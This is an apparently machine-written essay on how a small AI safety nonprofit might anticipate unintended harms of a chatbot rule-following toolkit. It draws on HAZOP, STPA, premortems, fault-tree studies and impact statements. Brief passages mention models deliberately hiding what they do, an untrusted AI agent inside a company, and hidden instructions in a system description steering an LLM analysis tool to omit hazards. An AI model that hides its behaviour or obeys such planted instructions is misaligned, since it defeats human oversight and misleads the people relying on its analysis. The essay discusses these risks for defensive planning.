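One method is to consider how people will respond to the rules and pressures around them. The government had set targets for recruiting and keeping participants, and cared less about whether the programme followed its original design. Youth workers under that pressure could be expected to look for participants who had no choice about attending, and they found pupils whose schools made them attend instead of going to lessons. Those pupils might then feel that everyone saw them as delinquents, and behave like delinquents as a result.

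Another method is to compare the programme with similar ones, ideally including some that worked and some that did harm. For example, some harmful programmes had selected teenagers for being at risk and brought together young people who encouraged each other's bad behaviour, while a successful American programme hadn't selected teenagers on that basis.

The last method is to ask people who know the local conditions. Managers could have told the evaluators that staff were extremely anxious about recruitment, and that many saw the programme mainly as a way to pay for work they were already doing.

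People rarely list possible harms in advance. Doing so is harder than with hindsight, but it still takes fairly little effort. Bonell and colleagues checked 43 plans for evaluating public health programmes, all paid for by the main British funder of such studies. Fourteen didn't mention harm, and only one included a plan to study how a harm might come about. Public health researchers have since produced more detailed guides, such as the CONSEQUENT framework for anticipating unintended effects (Stratil, Biallas and colleagues, 2024, *Development of an overarching framework*).

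Dark logic is good at finding harms that come from people's reactions, which tests on a model can't reveal. The nonprofit could compare its toolkit with training from human feedback, which also made chatbots easier to sell. It could also ask a few engineers at AI companies what they would do with the time the toolkit saved them, which would take an afternoon and might well be more useful than a week of speculation.

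### Guide words and control actions

Engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because a chemical plant that works as designed can still explode when someone uses it in a way the designers hadn't considered. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a design part by part and applies a fixed set of guide words to what each part is meant to do. For a pipe that should carry coolant, "no" suggests a blockage and "reverse" suggests coolant flowing backwards. The words are crude, but using them makes the team consider departures from the plan that it would otherwise skip.

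The same words work for a project. Here they are applied to one step in the toolkit's plan, in which a company installs the toolkit and its chatbot then follows the company's written rules.

| Guide word | What happens instead | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | The company switches the toolkit off because it slows the chatbot down, but still advertises it | Customers and regulators trust a safeguard that isn't running |
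| More | The chatbot follows its rules too rigidly | A rule about privacy stops it from reporting an emergency |
| Part of | The company writes rules only against embarrassing remarks | A polite chatbot still helps with dangerous requests |
| Reverse | The company writes a rule against reporting faults | The toolkit makes the chatbot better at hiding problems |
| Other than | A criminal gang writes the rules | The gang gets a dependable assistant |

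HAZOP works best when each part of a system can go wrong separately. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a newer method for harms that arise when people, organisations and machines give each other instructions, even if no single part has broken. Engineers use it for aircraft, cars and railways. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, divides it into four stages:

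1. Decide which losses you want to prevent, and which situations could lead to them under the worst conditions.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the instructions they give and the information they get back.
3. For each instruction, ask how it could lead to a loss if nobody gave it, if somebody gave it and it was wrong or unsuitable, if it came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or if it lasted too long or not long enough.
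4. Work out what could cause each of these failures.

Suppose the toolkit has a security flaw and every company that uses it needs a fix. The nonprofit might send nothing, because a company that noticed the flaw kept quiet about it. It might send a faulty fix that disables the toolkit everywhere at once. It might publish the details before companies have installed the fix, showing attackers how to get in. Or it might stop sending fixes after two years because its grant has run out, while hundreds of companies still depend on the toolkit. The methods above would not easily have uncovered that last problem. It means the nonprofit, which had planned only to release the toolkit, is also committing to maintain it for years.

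Mylius tried STPA on the safeguards around an AI agent that works inside an AI company and may not be trustworthy. He concluded that STPA can identify causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. He also found that the leading companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but don't describe a systematic way to identify hazards. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA into a guideline for AI systems in general, taking into account that nobody fully understands how they work or what they can do.

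The method takes a lot of work, because a real system has dozens of instructions and each can fail in several ways. It may still be worth the effort. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. He also expects language models to do a growing share of the analysis.

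### Four questions at every step

A small nonprofit won't carry out all these exercises. It can get much of their value from a single procedure:

1. Draw the intended path from the project to a lower risk, one step at a time.
2. At each step, ask four questions. Who else will use what this step produces? Who will change their behaviour because of it? What will it displace? What follows if the claim behind it is wrong?
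3. Give each path a sign and a rough size.
4. For each path that could matter, name an early warning sign that someone could notice before most of the harm is done.

The toolkit is meant to work in four steps. The nonprofit publishes it, companies install it, their chatbots follow written rules more reliably, and as a result fewer chatbots do something disastrous or help someone else do so.

The question about a wrong claim takes some care, because other safeguards may catch the failure. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If the safeguards always fail in the same circumstances, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques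 and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of their weaknesses. So the nonprofit should ask whether the toolkit would fail in the same situations as a company's other protections, for instance when a model is deliberately hiding what it does.

The next table shows what the procedure might produce. A plus means the path raises the risk of catastrophe. "Small" means a change of less than 0.1 percentage points, "medium" means 0.1 to 0.5 points, and "large" means more than 0.5 points. All the sizes are invented.

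| Question | Path | Sign | Rough size | Early warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who else will use it? | Criminals get chatbots that reliably follow their rules | + | Small | Security researchers find the toolkit's code in criminal software |
| Who else will use it? | Someone planning to seize power gets more obedient AI | + (power grab) | Unknown | Armed forces or security services ask for a version without safeguards |
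| Who will change their behaviour? | Engineers spend the time they save on capabilities | + | Medium | Companies move staff out of their safety teams |
| Who will change their behaviour? | Companies release powerful systems sooner | + | Medium to large | The time between training and release gets shorter |
| Who will change their behaviour? | Legislators relax, or learn that strict rules are practical | ? | Small | Politicians mention the toolkit in debates |
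| What will it displace? | Companies drop their own safety tests | + | Medium | Published test reports get shorter after installation |
| What will it displace? | A stronger team gives up on a better tool | + | Small | A similar project closes or loses its funding |
| What if the claim is wrong? | The toolkit works in English but makes some models worse in other languages | + | Small | Failure rates differ between languages in early tests |
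| What if the claim is wrong? | A flaw lets one attack work against every company that uses the toolkit | + | Small to medium | The same attack succeeds at two companies |

The nonprofit began by claiming that none of these paths existed. Their existence doesn't mean that the toolkit does net harm, since some overlap and several may be negligible. But small harms can add up. In the earlier example where the toolkit lowered the risk by 0.3 points overall, three overlooked harms of 0.1 points each would cancel the benefit.

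The nonprofit should ask the same four questions about the toolkit's benefits. Hospitals might use it, not just AI companies. It might replace a worse tool, or a careless company might match its rivals out of shame. Listing only the harms can make almost any project look bad, and a long list may just mean that its author was thorough.

The sizes are guesses, useful mainly for deciding which paths to investigate further. The two medium-sized harms that depend on how companies respond (dropping tests and freeing engineers) justify a few phone calls. The early release justifies more work than that, because its harm could be large enough to determine whether the project does more harm than good.

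A warning sign helps only if somebody is watching for it and has agreed in advance what to do when it appears. Klein thought premortems also help people notice problems sooner, because they have already imagined them. Some paths to harm give hardly any warning, though. For example, if a stronger team quietly decides not to start, the nonprofit will probably never hear of it.

### Dropping or redesigning the project

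80,000 Hours advises eliminating any option that might do great harm and choosing the best of the rest, provided the alternatives don't carry the same danger. A claim that large benefits outweigh large harms depends on getting the details of the estimate right, and the estimate is probably wrong. 80,000 Hours admits that this advice often doesn't settle the choice, because the options that could do the most good also tend to be the ones that could do the most harm. The nonprofit should certainly drop the toolkit if it has another project of similar value and can find no way to prevent the early releases.

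Once someone understands how a project causes harm, redesigning it is usually better than abandoning it. Bonell and colleagues describe youth groups that made drug use worse because the sessions had too little structure, which left teenagers free to encourage each other. That finding is a reason to run such groups with more structure.

Several of the toolkit's paths to harm have similar remedies. The nonprofit could test the toolkit in a dozen languages before release and make companies agree to keep their own safety tests. It could also set aside money for repairs, or delay the release until it has some. These changes have side effects too, so the four questions are worth going through again. For example, a demanding licence might drive away the careless companies that need the toolkit most.

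### Keeping results private

A research group can also limit what it publishes. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that most of the institute's results would now be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning they would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. AI researchers routinely post their papers online, and Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction it had seen so far to worries about dangerous research.

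MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it would take to align an AI, and it couldn't predict which of its insights might also improve capabilities. It thought its work could turn out to be like interval arithmetic or like probability theory, and that it might take years to find out which. In interval arithmetic, a computer returns an upper and a lower limit instead of a single number. This protects people from rounding errors and doesn't speed anything up, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, although a programmer can build a system that recognises cats without thinking much about probability theory.

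Its second reason had more to do with psychology. Researchers who expected to publish had been avoiding ideas that might prove dangerous, which cut them off from many of the ideas they most needed. They reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues immediately and consider its dangers only if someone wanted to release it.

MIRI conceded that it would be harder to work with outside researchers who cared about the same problems, and called this "a real cost". A reader's review, *On MIRI's new research directions*, judged the policy sensible for research progress but very bad for outreach and building the field.

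Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private research its leaders had been most excited about had "largely failed". Nate Soares, the executive director, couldn't tell whether the cause was poor execution, a flaw in the theory or the difficulty of the subject. He didn't blame secrecy, and his account gives no reason to. But because the research was private, outsiders had little chance to spot a mistake during the work, and anyone who later has the same idea can't learn much from how it failed.

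It is just as hard to show that the secrecy prevented any harm. The project was looking for an alternative to the methods behind modern machine learning, so its unfinished results probably wouldn't have helped companies much. But nobody could have been sure of that in 2018, and caution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears. How much secrecy hinders an organisation also depends on what it is trying to do. MIRI later made policy and communications its top focus, and it could hardly do that work in private.

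The toolkit does no good unless companies use it, so the nonprofit can't keep it secret. But it could publish its test results and share the code only with companies it has vetted, or give those companies a few months to find flaws before anyone else sees the code. MIRI's policy similarly allowed the institute to choose a different audience for each finding. Vetting takes time and money, and leaks become more likely as more companies receive the code.

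### Going ahead and watching

If the remaining harms look small compared with the benefit, the nonprofit can proceed and monitor them. It might begin with five companies and record how long each takes from training to release, how many people work on safety, and which tests the company runs itself. It would need the same information from before the toolkit arrived, and from a few similar companies without it, to tell a side effect of the toolkit from a change across the whole industry.

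The nonprofit should also write down what would make it stop. For example, it might agree to admit no new companies if two of the first five cut back their own tests. Such a rule is much easier to write before the launch, when nobody's job depends on the toolkit. It is also more useful while the nonprofit still controls who has the code. After a public release, the nonprofit can only stop sending repairs, which would leave every company that relies on the toolkit less safe.

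## How much such lists miss

The nonprofit can't tell from its nine-row table how many rows are missing. When psychologists and hospital researchers compared similar lists with fuller ones, the shorter lists usually left out a lot, and the people who relied on them seldom noticed.

### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published in 1978 on whether people notice when large parts of a tree are missing. Their tree showed why a car might not start, with six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

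Some students saw a tree with only three of the six main branches. If they had noticed the gap, they would have counted the missing failures under "all other problems". The table shows how far they did so, along with results for professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" if they had noticed everything | "Other" in fact |
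|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students moved only 16% of the failures from the removed branches to the catch-all branch in one version and 28% in the other, and spread the rest over the other branches they could still see. One version had no battery branch, although students with the full tree blamed the battery for about a quarter of all failures. Slovic and colleagues judged the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41%, but they still overlooked more than half, and only 29 mechanics took part.

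These people were judging someone else's list, which is easier to accept without checking than one's own. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: people may not think of the missing causes, they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Any of these could affect a donor reading the nonprofit's table, so if the donor sees no gaps, that is only weak evidence that the table is complete.

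Slovic and colleagues also collected cases in which experts had overlooked a way that disaster could happen. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. Dams and levees gave people a false sense of security, so they built more on flood plains. Floods became rarer, but each did so much more damage that the average yearly loss rose. Measured in dollars of flood damage, the offset ratio was above 1, though this leaves out what people gained from using the land.

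### Two hospital teams

Lists that people write themselves have gaps too. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examined the work of two teams from hospitals in the same British NHS trust. Each team had tried to list everything that could go wrong when staff give patients vancomycin or gentamicin, two antibiotics that need careful monitoring. The teams used the same method and divided the process into similar steps, from starting the drug to stopping it.

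Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams also scored the severity and ease of detection of failures so differently that they would have chosen different ones to fix first.

Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with other evidence. Other hospital staff named failures the teams had missed. Neither team had listed problems with skipped doses, although these were the most common failures in the trust's own incident reports.

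Two teams and one process are a small sample. But hospital staff give these drugs every day, while nobody has seen an AI safety toolkit change the course of AI development, so the nonprofit's list is probably no more complete than the hospital teams' lists.

### Estimating what both lists missed

Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a pond. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a third of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

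The nonprofit could do the same with two teams that work separately. Suppose one team lists 12 harms and the other lists 10, with 4 in common. The second team has found 4 of the first team's 12, or one third. If it is equally good at finding all the other harms, its 10 are a third of the total, which must be about 30. In general,

estimated total = (length of first list × length of second list) / number in common.

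Together, the teams have found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 harms, which leaves 12 that neither has seen. With numbers this small, the result is very rough. If the lists shared 5 harms, the estimated total would be 24, and if they shared 3, it would be 40. For the hospital teams, the formula gives about 147 possible failures, of which they found 83 and missed about 64.

This estimate is usually too low, because teams tend to find the same harms and miss the same ones. Suppose there are 40 harms. Each team has an even chance of finding each of 20 of them, but no chance of finding the other 20, which depend on something neither team knows about. Each list will have about 10 harms, with about 5 in common, so the estimate will be about 20. It counts the harms the teams could have found and leaves out the rest. The skipped doses in the hospitals may have been a blind spot of this kind.

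The estimate can also be too high. A team of engineers and a team of political scientists may list few of the same harms because they know about different things. Whoever compares the lists also has to decide whether "companies drop their own tests" and "companies feel too safe" are the same harm, and counting them separately reduces the overlap. But if both teams come from the AI safety community, shared blind spots seem the bigger problem, and the nonprofit should treat the estimate as closer to a minimum.

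The number of unseen harms also doesn't measure how much they matter. In the earlier example, the toolkit lowered the risk by 0.3 points overall, so 12 unseen harms averaging 0.025 points each would cancel the benefit. They could easily be smaller than that, or one could be larger than all the others combined.

A reader of the forum post *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* asked its author whether new harms were likely to appear. The author replied that people had known about everything on the list for several years, but that there were so many possibilities that they probably hadn't found them all. Several years without a new item could mean that the list is nearly complete, or that the same people keep looking in the same places, which is DiGiovanni's worry about how people discover considerations.

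### Whether premortems find more

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed. Klein's article on the method cites one experiment, published in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As *The premortem* explains, people in the experiment who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The experimenters didn't assess whether the reasons were any good, so Klein is wrong to say that imagining the event had already happened made people 30% better at finding the correct reasons for it.

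Even if all the extra reasons were good, a team that would otherwise have found 12 of 30 harms would find only about 16.

Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, also described in *The premortem*. They divided 101 experienced managers and engineers into small teams, taught each team either brainstorming or the premortem method, and gave it 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real case, so the experimenters knew what had gone wrong. A panel scored the answers without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the rare, serious risks that people had missed in the real case.

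A 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues measured confidence instead. They asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence about twice as much as listing its drawbacks did. That is useful for people who are too confident, but it doesn't show that the students found more of the plan's faults.

Premortems may also distract the team from its own mistakes. *Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports that participants tended to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. The nonprofit's engineers might therefore list a reckless rival before their own rushed testing, although the testing is much easier to fix.

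### What researchers write when a conference asks

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, both good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". The rate was 25% among theory papers, though the organisers had told authors they could opt out if their work had no foreseeable application. The average statement used 4.6 words for positive things and 3.6 for negative things.

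The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It discussed misuse, bias and energy use at length, but it did not discuss the possibility that the model would encourage other companies to build larger ones. Critics now consider this one of GPT-3's main harms, so even an unusually thorough statement can omit a major harm.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements. Bias came up in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and employment in 6%. Some authors mentioned only benefits. Efficiency came up more often than any of these topics, in 30%, generally as a benefit. On the X-Risk Sheet, researchers tick a box if their work improves efficiency, because this may speed up progress in AI capabilities.

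The researchers could probably have found more than these statements show. The organisers gave little guidance and said they wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement. In a survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to the conference, a majority had spent less than two hours on their statements.

NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021, and other conferences use similar ones. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) analysed 73,922 answers from EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. It found that 53% of authors dismissed the question about potential risks. In the conference's main track, when authors answered "no" to a question and had to explain why, 45% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictions. Some authors who said they had discussed the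 risks referred to a section that covered only technical limitations.

Word counts are a crude measure, since a short answer can be a good one. Jinnath and Zhao recommend a minimum length, but that might only produce longer excuses. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that such checklists make researchers think of ethics as bureaucracy. This seems to be what happens when nobody acts on the answers. The nonprofit has more reason to take its list seriously, because the answers affect what it does next, but its staff's jobs also depend on the toolkit.

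### Language models as list-makers

A language model can suggest a hundred harms in a minute, so the nonprofit might use one as its second team. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gathers some results from engineers' tests of models on hazard analysis. In one test, 64% of a model's responses contained something useful. In another, four leading models carried out HAZOP studies (the guide-word method), and only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe instructions that ChatGPT-4 listed for an STPA.

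Current models would probably do better than these older ones. But all three tests measured how many of the suggestions were good, not how many of the real hazards the models found, so the tests don't show how complete a model's list is.

Siddique thinks the order of work matters more than the quality of the model. An engineer who reads the model's list of hazards first will tend to think in its categories and spend her time checking its items instead of looking for others. If she does think of another hazard, she may doubt it because the model didn't list it, and her manager may give her less time because the model was quick. For a robot that cares for elderly people at home, a model might list mechanical faults and collisions, and the engineer might then not consider how someone with dementia would treat the robot.

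Suppose an engineer working alone finds 60% of the harms and a model finds 50%, independently of each other. If they work separately and combine their lists, they find

1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%.

If she reads the model's list first and then finds only 30% of what it missed, the total is 65%, which is better than the 60% she would find alone. Reading the model's list first does harm only if she then finds less than 20% of what it missed. So a model can be worth using in either order, but she should write her own list first. Siddique's argument is theoretical and these numbers are invented, so the size of the loss is not established.

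Lists from two different models won't be independent. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. Two models' lists would therefore overlap heavily, and the formula would underestimate how many harms were missing from both.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, and applies the tool to itself. One hazard it listed was that instructions hidden in a system's description could make the tool play down or omit that system's hazards. This matters to anyone who pastes a project's own documents into such a tool. But a tool's analysis of itself is likely to miss the same kinds of hazard as its other analyses.

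### When only one group has to miss the harm

Because of the unilateralist's curse, a harmful project that several groups could carry out may go ahead because of the group with the worst list. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Even if each of the ten groups in the earlier example had only a 10% chance of misjudging the harmful toolkit, instead of 15%, the chance that at least one would release it is

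1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

With twenty groups, it is 88%. Each group can be right nine times out of ten and the harmful project will still probably happen.

Voting would almost remove the problem, because the chance that six or more of the ten groups would make the same mistake is only about 1 in 7,000. But this assumes that their mistakes are independent. If all ten groups learned about AI risk from the same few writers, they may all overlook the same harm. In the extreme case, they are either all right or all wrong, so the chance that somebody acts falls to 10%, but consulting the others is useless. The nonprofit will therefore learn most by consulting people who don't already think as it does.

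Giving every group a veto creates the opposite problem. If each of the ten groups has a 10% chance of misjudging a good project as harmful, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it.

### Benefits that nobody listed

Searching only for harms can block good work even when no one vetoes it. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely danger makes it easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely, whatever the evidence shows. Their example is recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different organisms. The scientists who first raised its remote risks were praised as responsible, but the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the scientists soon regretted speaking out. Within a few years, the technique was producing human insulin for people with diabetes.

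A second fault-tree study found a milder version of this effect. People who saw the full tree thought a car was more likely to fail to start than people who saw a tree with missing branches, although the cars were the same. The extra detail may have corrected an underestimate or created an overestimate. A donor who reads nine ways the toolkit could do harm may likewise think harm is more likely.

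In the earlier example, the toolkit had 1.0 points of benefit and 0.7 points of harm. Suppose a week's search finds another 0.4 points of harm. The offset ratio rises to 1.1, so the nonprofit cancels the project. But if another week spent looking for benefits would have found another 0.3 points of benefit, the ratio would have been about 0.85, and cancelling would have been a mistake.

The nonprofit should therefore ask each team for unexpected benefits as well as harms, and can use the two-list estimate for both. Spending somewhat more time on harms still makes sense, because the people who proposed the toolkit will already have thought hard about its benefits.

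### When to stop

Nanayakkara and colleagues stopped reading impact statements at 300, when each new one added little to the themes they had already found. The nonprofit can use a similar rule to decide how many teams to ask. In the example with 30 harms, each team finds about one in three. A third team would add about 4 of the 12 that nobody had found, a fourth would add 2 or 3 more, and a fifth about 2. Harms that none of these people could think of would still be missing, however many teams took part.

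A better rule compares the size of newly found harms with the toolkit's overall benefit. Suppose the largest new harm found by the latest team is worth 0.02 points. If the toolkit lowers the risk by 0.3 points overall, fifteen more harms of that size would cancel the benefit, and the nonprofit can reasonably stop looking. If the toolkit lowers the risk by only 0.05 points, three more would be enough, so the nonprofit should keep looking or redesign the toolkit.

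Two separate lists and a comparison are probably enough for a trial with five companies, which the nonprofit could end at any time. At least one list should come from people outside AI safety. A language model can add to the lists once everyone has finished writing. Before a public release, which the nonprofit can't undo, a third team would be worth adding, preferably one that includes somebody who opposes the project.

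Beyond that point, the nonprofit would probably learn more by watching the trial than by making longer lists. The hospitals' incident reports already included the skipped doses that both teams had missed.
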